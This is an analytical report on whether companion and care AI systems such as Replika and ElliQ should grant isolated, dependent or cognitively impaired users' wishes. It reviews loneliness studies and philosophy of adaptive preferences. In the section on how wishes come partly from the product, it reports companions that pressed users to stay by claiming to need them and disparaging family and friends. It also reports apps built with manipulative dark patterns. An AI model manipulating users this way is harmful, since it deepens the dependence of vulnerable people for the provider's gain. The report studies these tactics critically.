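# Loneliness, dependence and dementia: when should a companion or care AI not follow a user's wishes?

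## Companion AI, care AI and the wishes in question

Companion AI is any AI system that a person uses for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. Care AI is a chatbot, speaker or robot that keeps an older, ill or disabled person company, reminds them of things or comforts them. Users of either sometimes ask for another hour of talk, a promise that nobody else matters to the system, or the same comforting answer for the tenth time that day. These requests often raise no concern, but some of the people who make them are isolated, some are emotionally dependent on the system, and some are losing the mental capacity to weigh what they ask for. The question is whether the system should still do what these people ask and, if not, what could justify refusing them.

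Replika, a phone app, is a current example of companion AI. A new user answers a long questionnaire about their desires and mental health, designs a single companion, and then sees it as an animated figure in its own room. The app also shows a "diary", which adds to the illusion that the companion goes on living while the app is closed. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) tested Replika and four rivals (Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi), chosen for their large user bases. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

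Intuition Robotics' ElliQ is a care AI that gives medication reminders, checks in daily and helps people keep in touch with family. It looks like a small table lamp with an eyeless head that lights up and swivels, and it starts conversations without waiting for the user, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington*. In March 2026 Washington became the first US state to let Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, reimburse the device for older adults living alone, according to Pluribus News' *As America’s population ages, states are looking to AI*. The company's announcement, *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026), reports that participants in a Washington pilot engaged with ElliQ 60 times a day on average and that 95% reported less loneliness. The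 vendor chose to publicise these figures, and they rest partly on participants' self-reports.

### How common such use is

Most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps like Replika. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before a four-week experiment. A third (33%) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had turned to general-purpose systems and 5% to products designed for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have used it this way.

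Part of the explanation may be that people do not set out to find a companion. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support often emerges while people are using AI for an ordinary task. It also cites a survey in which about a quarter of US users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which such support makes up about 3% of all interactions.

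Other surveys give higher and lower figures, mostly because they ask different questions. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) found that 20.2% of 2,002 UK adults had ever used an AI companion on a platform such as Replika or Character.AI. Nearly a third of those users had tried one only once or twice, while 44% (about 9% of the whole sample) used one at least weekly. These numbers are probably too high for the country as a whole, because the respondents came from an online research panel and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the public in an Ipsos survey that Enock and Margetts cite.

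Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of US adults who go online make significant social or emotional use of AI, and a third of those users considered the AI a friend. In an earlier national survey that asked about "social companionship", the figure was 16%. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that these users were lonelier than the others, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness leads people to the AI or the AI adds to their loneliness.

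Daily use is much rarer than occasional use, but 4% of UK adults is still roughly two million people. Nobody has a comparable figure for people with dementia, and an online questionnaire is unlikely to reach them.

### More time, exclusivity, reassurance

An engagement preference is a user's wish about the interaction itself, rather than about something it produces, such as a recipe or a corrected letter. This report concerns wishes for more interaction, for exclusivity and for reassurance, which are distinct but often occur together.

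More interaction takes up the user's time, and the harm, if any, is mostly in what that time replaces. Exclusivity is a commitment. The user may want to be the AI's only partner, or may want no one but the AI. Five of the people interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) had developed a sense of ownership and exclusivity over an AI partner. Users discuss among themselves what exclusivity could mean with a product that talks to everyone. One post in *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025) reasons that all instances share an algorithm but each is independent, so the bond is unique. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test, lists it as a fault if a companion in an established relationship expresses love for someone else, and marks one failed conversation down because the companion didn't reaffirm the exclusivity the pair had agreed on.

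Users who seek reassurance are usually asking for an answer they already have. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) examines online posts by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who take their fears to a chatbot. One poster described getting an answer, moving on to the next fear and ending up worse. Many asked others on the forum how to stop, so they were acting on a wish they would rather not have had.

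A user's wish can also come partly from the product. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) studies AI companions that tried to keep users from leaving. The companions said they needed their users, called the relationship irreplaceable and sometimes added that family and friends would not understand. One woman's companion kept asking her to reassure him of her love. If she later asks for exclusivity, the product will have helped create that wish.

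Three invented people show how these wishes combine with isolation, dependence and loss of capacity.

- Daniel has been isolated since he moved to a new city. He asks his companion to talk with him every evening, and says he no longer needs people.
- Mira is attached to her companion and asks it to promise that she is its only one. She cannot cut down.
- Ruth has moderate dementia. Twenty times a day she asks her care device whether her husband is coming. He is dead. When visitors arrive she sends them away.

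All of them are adults, and none is asking for anything that would obviously hurt someone else. An outside observer might even think they were satisfied customers. ElliQ's caregiver app lets relatives monitor engagement, but Ruth's twenty questions would hardly stand out, since users in a pilot averaged 60 exchanges a day.

### When a wish binds

A wish binds an AI if it settles what the AI should do. A wish that does not bind may still count as one reason among others. In medicine, a competent patient's refusal of an operation is binding, but a surgeon weighs the same patient's request for one and may say no. Most engagement preferences are requests, which is some reason to doubt that they bind. But a request for conversation is much easier to grant than a request for surgery, and the person asking usually knows what their evenings are like better than any developer does.

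Overriding a wish means not doing what the user asks because of how the wish arose or what fulfilling it would do to the user. Suppose Mira wants her companion AI to promise that she is its only one. If it refuses because the same model talks to many other people and the promise would be false, it is being honest, as it would be with any user. It overrides her wish only if it refuses because the promise would strengthen an attachment she cannot loosen.

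There are several steps between obeying Daniel and shutting him out, each reaching further into his life. The companion can give his wish less weight, talking with him in the evenings but also considering his need for sleep when he asks for another hour. It can decline a particular request and leave the rest to him. It can steer him by carrying on the conversation while trying to change what he wants from it, perhaps with questions about people he has met. Or someone, probably a company, a relative or a legislature, can prevent the use altogether with a time limit or a closed account. Steering is in one way more intrusive than refusing, though it sounds gentler, because Daniel may never notice it, whereas he can see a refusal and argue with it. A reason that justifies one of these steps may fall well short of justifying the next.

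### Why the question arises for AI

Friends and nurses get such requests too, but AI differs from them first in its training. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they rate higher. Kirk and colleagues point out that this teaches a model to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, although people use it for months. In their experiment, early ratings overstated how engaging people would find a bond-building AI after a month of use. A system trained this way has learned what pleases people now, but Daniel's present wish might differ from his later judgement.

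Companion apps can also make money from users' attachment. The five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested all contained substantial "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that manipulate users' choices or information to benefit the designer and disadvantage the user. These were meant to increase spending and engagement. The researchers bought subscriptions and in-app currency to see what was behind the paywalls. HiWaifu, one of the five, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat, so even a free user's return visits can earn revenue. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, describes how subscriptions turn emotional attachment into economic dependence, because the company sets the terms of access and users pay to keep a relationship they value.

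Care AI has a different customer. In Washington the state pays, and Dor Skuler, chief executive of Intuition Robotics, told Fierce Healthcare that the firm had to recast ElliQ's benefits as a return on investment for insurers. But engagement is still part of the sales case, so a company that grants users' wishes for more engagement is usually serving its own interests too. This does not make the wishes mistaken, but "we give people what they ask for" is a poor defence, because the company would have had reason to grant the wishes even if they were bad for users.

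Human companions have limits that nobody needs to justify, because they get tired and have jobs and children. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and remarked that it never tired and never replied more slowly. If an AI is to have a limit, someone has to choose it. The paper also notes that standard methods for fitting an AI to human goals treat those goals as stable and fixed before the interaction begins, whereas in a long relationship the AI helps to form them. An AI instructed to do what the user prefers can therefore satisfy preferences that it helped produce.

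### Preferences or the norms of a role

One view is that a companion or care AI should aim to satisfy its users' preferences. A rival view is that it should follow the norms of a role, as a good nurse does, even when a user asks for something else.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things that "preference" can mean. An AI could follow a user's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences shown by the user's behaviour, or the preferences the user would have if rational and informed. It could also follow the user's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, or moral values. For Mira, these may well conflict. She tells the AI to make the promise, but she might intend only to feel secure. Her behaviour reveals a preference for using the AI more and more, though she might prefer to use it less if she were informed and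 reflected calmly.

Gabriel finds three problems with revealed preferences. First, people prefer things that harm them because they are ignorant or addicted, or because they give little weight to the future. Second, people have preferences about how others should behave, and satisfying these can restrict others' freedom. Third, preferences adapt to circumstances. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel notes that people with few opportunities may come to want less because they believe this is all they can hope for. The problem of harm may apply to Mira, and the problem of adaptation to Daniel. Using informed preferences instead would remove errors of fact and reasoning, but Gabriel doubts that this is enough, since a well-informed person who reasons flawlessly about how to achieve their ends can still have self-destructive ends. He proposes aligning AI with principles that let users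 direct it within objective limits.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that if someone's preferences have adapted to an "oppressive or addictive" environment, the new ones are no better informed than the old, so more information about the user will not tell the AI which set to serve. Serving the current preferences risks pushing them further in a bad direction. They conclude that an AI with a particular role should meet the standards appropriate to that role, and that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not pretend to be sure what a person wants. It can put the person's values ahead of an immediate request, it leaves hard choices to them, and it does not manipulate them. They add that training already works somewhat like this, because the people who rate a model's answers typically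 judge whether they are helpful or harmless, and seldom report what they would want as users.

Both the preference-based view and the role-based view can support either granting or refusing a wish. A preference-based companion might decline Mira's request because she would reject the wish on reflection, and a role-based one might go on talking to Daniel every evening because a good assistant does not try to run his life. To justify a refusal on the preference-based view, the developer needs evidence about what this particular user would want. The role-based view requires an account of the role instead, and there isn't a settled one for companions. A lover may promise to have no one else, but it would be badly wrong for a nurse to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant, which is not what Mira signed up for. They want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for each role,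 so people's preferences would still shape those standards. The role-based view looks most useful for Ruth, whose device plainly does a carer's work and whose present wishes are the hardest of the three to interpret. It offers the least guidance on Daniel, who is competent and clear about what he wants, and whose companion has no defined role.

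## What companion AI does for lonely people

Anyone who would refuse Daniel another hour with his AI companion for his own good must believe that the hour would harm him. If he is lonely, the natural worry is that it would make him lonelier. Several experiments and surveys bear on this. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the researchers measured loneliness at different times, and because some told people how much to use the AI while others let them choose.

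### Loneliness, isolation and solitude

Loneliness is the distress of having less social connection than one wants. Social isolation means having few contacts, which an observer could check without asking how the person feels. Solitude is being alone, which many people seek out. Someone can be lonely despite having a large family, or isolated without being lonely, like a contented hermit. Daniel is isolated, but he says he no longer needs people, so he might not be lonely.

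Psychologists often measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire of 20 statements (three in a shorter version) such as "I am no longer close to anyone". To measure isolation, they ask how many friends and relatives a person is close to.

Loneliness is a gap between the relationships someone has and those they want, so Daniel's score would fall if he made friends, but also if he gave up wanting any, and the questionnaire would not distinguish the two. Feeling close to an AI does not necessarily make someone less lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt most bonded with it. Members of the more bonded groups felt more cared for and connected in their relationship with the AI, but the groups differed only weakly in how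 lonely they were.

### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that companions help comes from experiments in the working paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024; a later version appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026). In one experiment, online workers were randomly assigned to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The companion ran on a version of GPT-3, now a very old model. Average loneliness, on a scale up to 100, fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. It did not change significantly with YouTube, and it rose from 41.2 to 46.1 with doing nothing.

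The effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and so were the groups (54 people with the companion, 46 with the stranger). The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension question, although the results held when these people were included. The comparison with a human is also less impressive than it sounds, because the human was a stranger on a paid survey site who typed with the participant for about 15 minutes, and few people would choose that to relieve loneliness.

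Participants had expected less from the companion than they got. This is awkward for anyone who wants to discount users' wishes because people misjudge what is good for them, since here they erred by being too pessimistic. (They were not established users, who may err in the other direction.)

In a second experiment, participants talked for 15 minutes a day for a week with a companion that ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations, while a control group only reported their loneliness each day. Among the 314 people who finished the week with the companion, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six.

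But most of the relief had gone by the next day. If the daily drops of six points had added up over the week, people would have ended it hardly lonely at all. Loneliness did fall gradually over the week, but it fell at least as fast in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest this may be because a daily questionnaire can itself feel like someone checking in. So the experiment shows that a user can get temporary relief every day, but not that a week of it makes anyone lastingly less lonely. The control group's improvement also shows why the loneliness figure from ElliQ's Washington pilot is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have said the same with no device.

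De Freitas and colleagues think talking to a companion helps mainly because of "feeling heard", the sense that someone has understood you and responded with attention and respect. They compared a companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very limited chatbot. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that instructing the companion to be friendly and caring made users feel more heard, which explained how much their loneliness fell. The assistant helped only slightly. If this is right, a developer cannot easily remove the warmth that people become attached to without also losing the relief from loneliness.

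### After weeks of use

Trials that measured loneliness after two weeks or more have found much less benefit. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues recruited 296 first-semester university students, who are at risk of loneliness because they have just left home or changed cities. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI friend called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person were less lonely at the end, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it.

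The researchers had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. So caring words were not enough to make these students less lonely two weeks later. Li suggests that the students lacked the chance to give something back. They were more likely to answer empathy with empathy when they were talking to a person.

The trial favoured the humans somewhat. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered anything from one session to the next. A fellow student can also become a friend, and the pairs were the most likely of the three groups to carry on after the study ended. This is a real advantage of people rather than a design flaw, but it means the trial compared a chatbot with the start of a friendship,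 not just with texting.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 ordinary adults to either chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. Participants who most wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. That impact could be good or bad, so the finding is a reason to watch such users but not evidence that Replika hurt them.

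The largest of these trials had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The trial randomly assigned each of them to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

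In March 2025 the researchers reported small differences between these conditions, such as less loneliness with the voices and more with personal topics. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), apparently a later account of the same trial, reports no significant effect of any assigned condition, so the earlier differences are too unreliable to base a design rule on. Participants overall ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less, but no group went without the chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

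A few minutes a day with an AI at a researcher's request seems neither to cure loneliness nor to cause it, and the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues likewise found no effect on well-being. But real companion users talk for much longer. The social users whom Sahandi and Banks studied reported an average of about five and a half hours a week, or 47 minutes a day, compared with 5.3 minutes a day in the trial by Fang and colleagues. The trials therefore provide some evidence about a person who tries a companion for a few weeks, but very little about Mira.

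### Heavy users are lonelier, but why?

Most of the alarming findings concern people who chose to use AI a lot. Fang and colleagues asked participants to use a chatbot for only five minutes a day, but their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who spent more time ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with real people, whichever version they had. The trial randomly assigned the version of the chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. Its findings about time spent are therefore correlations, like those from a survey, and don't show that longer use caused these outcomes.

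Lonely people have more reason to talk, so one would expect heavy users to be lonelier than light ones even if AI had no effect on loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues analysed about 3,200 conversations on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot app, and found that those in which the user mentioned being lonely lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the others.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes the simplest form of this problem but not all of it. Suppose a participant's marriage breaks up in the second week, and she then talks to the chatbot every night and is very lonely by the fourth week. Her data would look the same as those of someone the chatbot had made lonely.

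*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. The researchers also obtained chat histories from 237 of them. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner". People who used it for companionship had lower well-being, whether the researchers identified them by their stated reason, their description of the chatbot or their chats. When the researchers used the stated reason, the link was stronger among people who used the chatbot intensively and among those who disclosed more about themselves. Among all users, however, those who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being on average. The study surveyed people only once, and the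 researchers accept that unhappy people may simply be more likely to look for companionship.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but not that using chatbots made people feel less connected. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory and urge caution. If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other, but the evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots looks stronger to me than the evidence that chatbots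 make people lonelier, which appeared with only one of the two measures.

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the most careful attempt to establish cause without an experiment. They found Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They then matched these users with similar people who posted about ChatGPT and its rivals, about voice assistants or about no AI at all, and compared how each group's language changed. If everyone on Reddit grew gloomier in 2023, the comparison would cancel that out. Relative to the comparison groups, the Replika users came to use more language of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but they also wrote more about other people and expressed more grief.

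The method works only if the Replika users would have changed in the same way as their matches without Replika, and there is good reason to doubt that. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that many of the 18 users interviewed said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up. A bereaved person's posts would probably have grown sadder with or without Replika, and matching on the previous year's posts cannot account for a bereavement that has just happened.

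An experiment that randomizes the amount of use would settle the matter. Researchers could assign volunteers to ten, 30 or 90 minutes a day, follow them for several months and compare them by the time assigned, even if some ignored it. Randomization would spread lonely people and people about to lose a partner evenly across the groups. But asking lonely people to spend 90 minutes a day on something that might harm them is ethically uncomfortable. A better version might take people who already use a companion heavily and give a randomly chosen half of them a daily limit. That would test the restriction a developer would place on Daniel, including whether the limit itself upsets people. Without such a trial, it is reasonable to suspect that more time will make him lonelier, but that suspicion is a weak ground for refusing him.

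### What an hour with the AI replaces

The most likely way for a companion AI to cause loneliness is displacement, in which time with the AI replaces time with people. To look for this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions*, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. At the second survey, the people most engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. After accounting for time in person, the researchers found no significant link between chatbot engagement and well-being.

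This fits the idea that chatbots displace time with people, but the effect is tiny. Someone whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each extra standard deviation of that time was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. The researchers asked about time in person only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots had replaced time with friends or whether people whose friends had moved away turned to chatbots. How much people used chatbots at the start had no direct link to their well-being a year later.

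Even if AI companions displace time with friends, they don't affect everyone equally. Let *b* be the benefit of an hour with the AI, *h* the benefit of an hour with a friend, and *p* the share of AI hours that would otherwise have been spent with friends. If the other hours would have gone to something neutral, the average net benefit of an hour with the AI is *b* − *ph*. Suppose *b* is 1 and *h* is 3. Someone with nobody to see has a *p* of zero and gains 1 per hour, while someone who would have spent half of those hours with friends loses 0.5. AI use becomes a net loss when *p* exceeds one third. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a single time limit for all users would most hurt those whose AI use takes the least time away from friends.

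Daniel's case is harder than the formula suggests because, although he has no friend to see tonight, he might have one next year if he spent some of his evenings looking. Loneliness normally pushes people to seek company, and a companion that relieves it every evening may remove that motivation. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the Aalto researchers, believes that a companion's undemanding support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships" until people stop reaching out. But some users her team interviewed rehearsed difficult conversations with the AI before having them with a real person, such as a supervisor. For someone shy, this practice could lead to more human contact. Nobody has shown which effect is more common.

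Displacement can also harm people who never used the AI. Zhang and colleagues note in their follow-up study that when someone spends an evening with an AI companion, a friend or relative loses that evening's company too. Ruth's visitors likewise lose her company when she sends them away.

### Who benefits

In the Character.AI survey, people with small social circles were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but this use was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree whether people's circles were small or large. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" between the two groups by more than six to one. Companions did not appear to make up for missing friends or to do extra harm to people without them. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account of the research,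 goes further than these findings.

However, intensive chatbot use in the survey went with higher well-being most clearly among people with few friends, as one would expect if they give up less by spending an hour with the AI. The researchers focused on the other side of this result, that having many friends made less difference to the well-being of intensive users, and took it as a possible sign that heavy use weakens the benefits of friendship. The result is only a correlation, and it covers intensive use of every kind, not companionship in particular.

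In a Chinese survey of 1,090 people, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026, *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*) sorted respondents into five groups by the kinds of support they got from AI. The 378 who relied on it most for comfort and company had the lowest average well-being (1.7, against 3.6 among those who got least from AI) and reported the least support from people in their lives. The researchers present these figures as descriptive, and the figures do not establish cause.

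If people with friends use AI as an extra while people without friends use it as a replacement, companions could widen the social gap between them. Cost may widen it further, because a chatbot is far cheaper than a paid visitor. People running public programmes for the poor and isolated therefore have an obvious reason to buy the chatbot, while better-off families go on paying for human company. None of the studies here has tested whether this is happening. The possibility is a poor reason to deny Daniel his evenings with the AI, since that would not give him a friend, but a better reason to ask what else a public programme offers him.

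These trials are a poor guide to how companions affect older people who live alone, the group that matters most for care AI. Li and Dunn studied students, and participants in the other trials were mostly adults from online panels, with an average age between 34 and 41. Dunn says companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, because they have fewer chances to meet someone than students do. De Freitas and colleagues cite mixed evidence on older technology, including reviews in which robot pets did not significantly reduce loneliness and more promising studies with older adults. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, older participants tended to be more emotionally dependent on the chatbot by the end, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis of people who were mostly of working age. An isolated 80-year-old could well gain more from a companion than a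 student would, and also find it harder to give up.

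## Wishes shaped by isolation

Daniel asks for more time with his AI companion and says he no longer needs people. Perhaps this suits him. Or perhaps he went so long without a friend that it became easier to stop wanting one, and he would change his mind if he had somebody to see. In that case his wish is an adaptive preference, meaning one that was shaped by a lack of good options and might change if better ones were available. Philosophers widely agree that such preferences are suspect in some way, but they disagree about what makes them suspect, and so about whether Daniel has one.

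### What makes a preference adaptive

In the standard example, which comes from a fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the story to argue against utilitarianism, here the view that society should aim to satisfy people's wants. On that view, keeping the fox from the grapes is no loss, because the fox thinks they are sour. Elster doubts that this preference could justify keeping the grapes from him, since he holds it only because he expects to go without them.

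Elster's notion covers only cases like that of the fox, who stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach and did not notice the change. Elster does not object to deliberate character planning, in which someone sees that an option is closed and trains himself to want something else, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. He also excludes changes of mind that come from experience. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum explains in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* that he distinguishes these from adaptation by whether the change would reverse. A person who prefers the city while living there and the country after moving there has adapted, whereas people seldom unlearn what experience has taught them.

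Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the fox's lack of awareness matters because some influences work only while they stay hidden. He points out that hunger and tiredness also arise without anyone deciding on them, yet nobody thinks the wish for dinner suspect. But suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and a viewer leaves wanting some. If she finds out, she may discover her own reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the craving, but she can no longer sincerely explain her wish as she did before. Similarly, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Colburn calls this covert influence and thinks it undermines autonomy because the person has not really decided for himself what is worth having.

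Amartya Sen, the economist on whom Gabriel draws, worries more about deprivation than about hidden mechanisms. Sen's lectures *The Standard of Living* (1985) describe people defeated by life who "come to lack the courage to desire" what luckier people take for granted. They may still value those things but have stopped hoping for them, so satisfying their few remaining desires doesn't show that they are living well. Sen still treats desires as evidence of what a person values, but he denies that desiring something makes it valuable.

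Nussbaum retells one of Sen's examples. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6% described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived in health and nutrition. Many of these women had probably never expected to be well, so they had no earlier desire to give up. Sen's account covers such cases, although the fable does not.

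Nussbaum also thinks Elster's account is too broad. Children want to fly like birds, and she once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people drop such ambitions when they discover their limits, much as the fox gave up on the grapes, and are probably better off. She argues that explaining why a woman's acceptance of beatings is different requires a theory of which goods people have a right to. Her own list of central capabilities includes bodily health, bodily integrity and affiliation, meaning the ability to live with and care about others.

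The philosopher Serene Khader is also concerned with basic goods but gives more weight to the person's own judgement. She considers a preference adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change after reflection and in better conditions. People with such preferences still bargain, plan and understand much of their own situation. Khader resists defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy because that definition makes it too easy for outsiders to stop listening to the people who have them.

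### Is Daniel the fox?

That depends partly on facts about Daniel that his companion may not have. If he joined two clubs in his first month in the city, nobody talked to him, and by spring he had concluded that the people there were shallow, he closely resembles the fox. Suppose instead that he thought it over, accepted that his night shifts would make friendship impractical until next year, and decided to enjoy what he could have in the meantime. Elster would call this character planning and would not object to it.

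For Sen, it hardly matters whether we consider the bitter Daniel or the philosophical one, because both lack friends and contentment does not make up for that. Nussbaum would probably agree, though she makes capability the political goal, so Daniel should be *able* to have friends, and if he is, he is free to stay at home. On Khader's account, his present preference is a candidate for being adaptive if he would accept an invitation from a few likeable colleagues and, after thinking it over, want to go out with them again. If he would still rather talk to his companion, it isn't, even if his life looks bleak to an observer.

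A man who has been solitary since childhood falls outside Elster's definition, because he never wanted company and so never gave it up, but he could easily fall within Sen's.

Daniel says that he wants an hour of conversation tonight and that he doesn't need people. Elster proposed a rough test for wants of this kind, which Nussbaum quotes. It holds that necessity cannot have shaped a want if the person is free to do the thing and also free not to. Daniel can open the app or leave it closed, so his wish for the hour passes. His wish to live without people fails, because he has no friends to see even if he wanted to. His view of people is therefore the attitude that most resembles sour grapes, and it is not a request to the AI.

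### From isolation to a wish that does not bind

The case for discounting Daniel's wish runs roughly as follows.

1. Isolation produced the wish.
2. A wish produced by isolation does not show what is good for the person.
3. An AI should not treat a wish as binding if it does not show what is good for the person.

The argument that his companion doesn't have to treat his wish for more time as decisive is weaker at each step than it first appears.

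Many people want to talk to an AI even when a human is available, so the wish does not necessarily come from isolation. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, recruited 1,951 people for three studies. Each participant recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, although a human was just as easy to pick. Fear of judgement was a large part of the reason. On a seven-point scale, those who chose the AI expected a human to be almost two points more judgemental than the AI, while those who chose a human expected no difference.

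The human option, however, was a stranger. In a fourth study, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. "Human" could mean a friend or a partner, and people could choose more than one answer. At the start of the study, 82% chose a human and 25% chose a chatbot. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, but the results fit the idea that people prefer AI to strangers but not to friends. Daniel knows no one in his new city, so isolation probably explains part of his wish, though not necessarily all of it.

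Mengqi Shi (2026) goes further in *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, concluding from research with older adults that preferences formed when alternatives are limited "cannot be treated as freely chosen". The older adults described turning to AI because the people close to them were unavailable, they feared being a burden or they wanted to save face. But everyone's alternatives are limited. People choose a spouse from the few thousand people they happen to meet, and nobody infers that the choice wasn't free. An argument for discounting a wish has to rest on *how* limited the person's options were, or on how those limits affected their judgement.

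**Does such a wish fail to show what is good for him?** Daniel may simply be making the best of poor options. A lonely man who knows what he is missing would most like to spend the evening with friends, then with the AI, and would least like to spend it with neither. He chooses the AI because he can't spend the evening with friends. His preferences have not adapted to his isolation, and if an old friend moved to the city, he would spend the evening with that friend instead.

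If his preferences have adapted to isolation, he ranks an evening with the AI above one with friends, and that ranking may well be mistaken. But whether or not they have adapted, he prefers the AI to being alone, and he will be alone if it refuses him. He may undervalue friends because they seem out of reach, yet still judge the AI and an empty flat accurately. His wish is then poor evidence that he is better off without people, but still fairly good evidence that tonight he is better off with the AI than with nobody. Refusing him makes sense only if the AI does harm in some other way, or if an evening alone would send him out to find friends, and there is little evidence for either.

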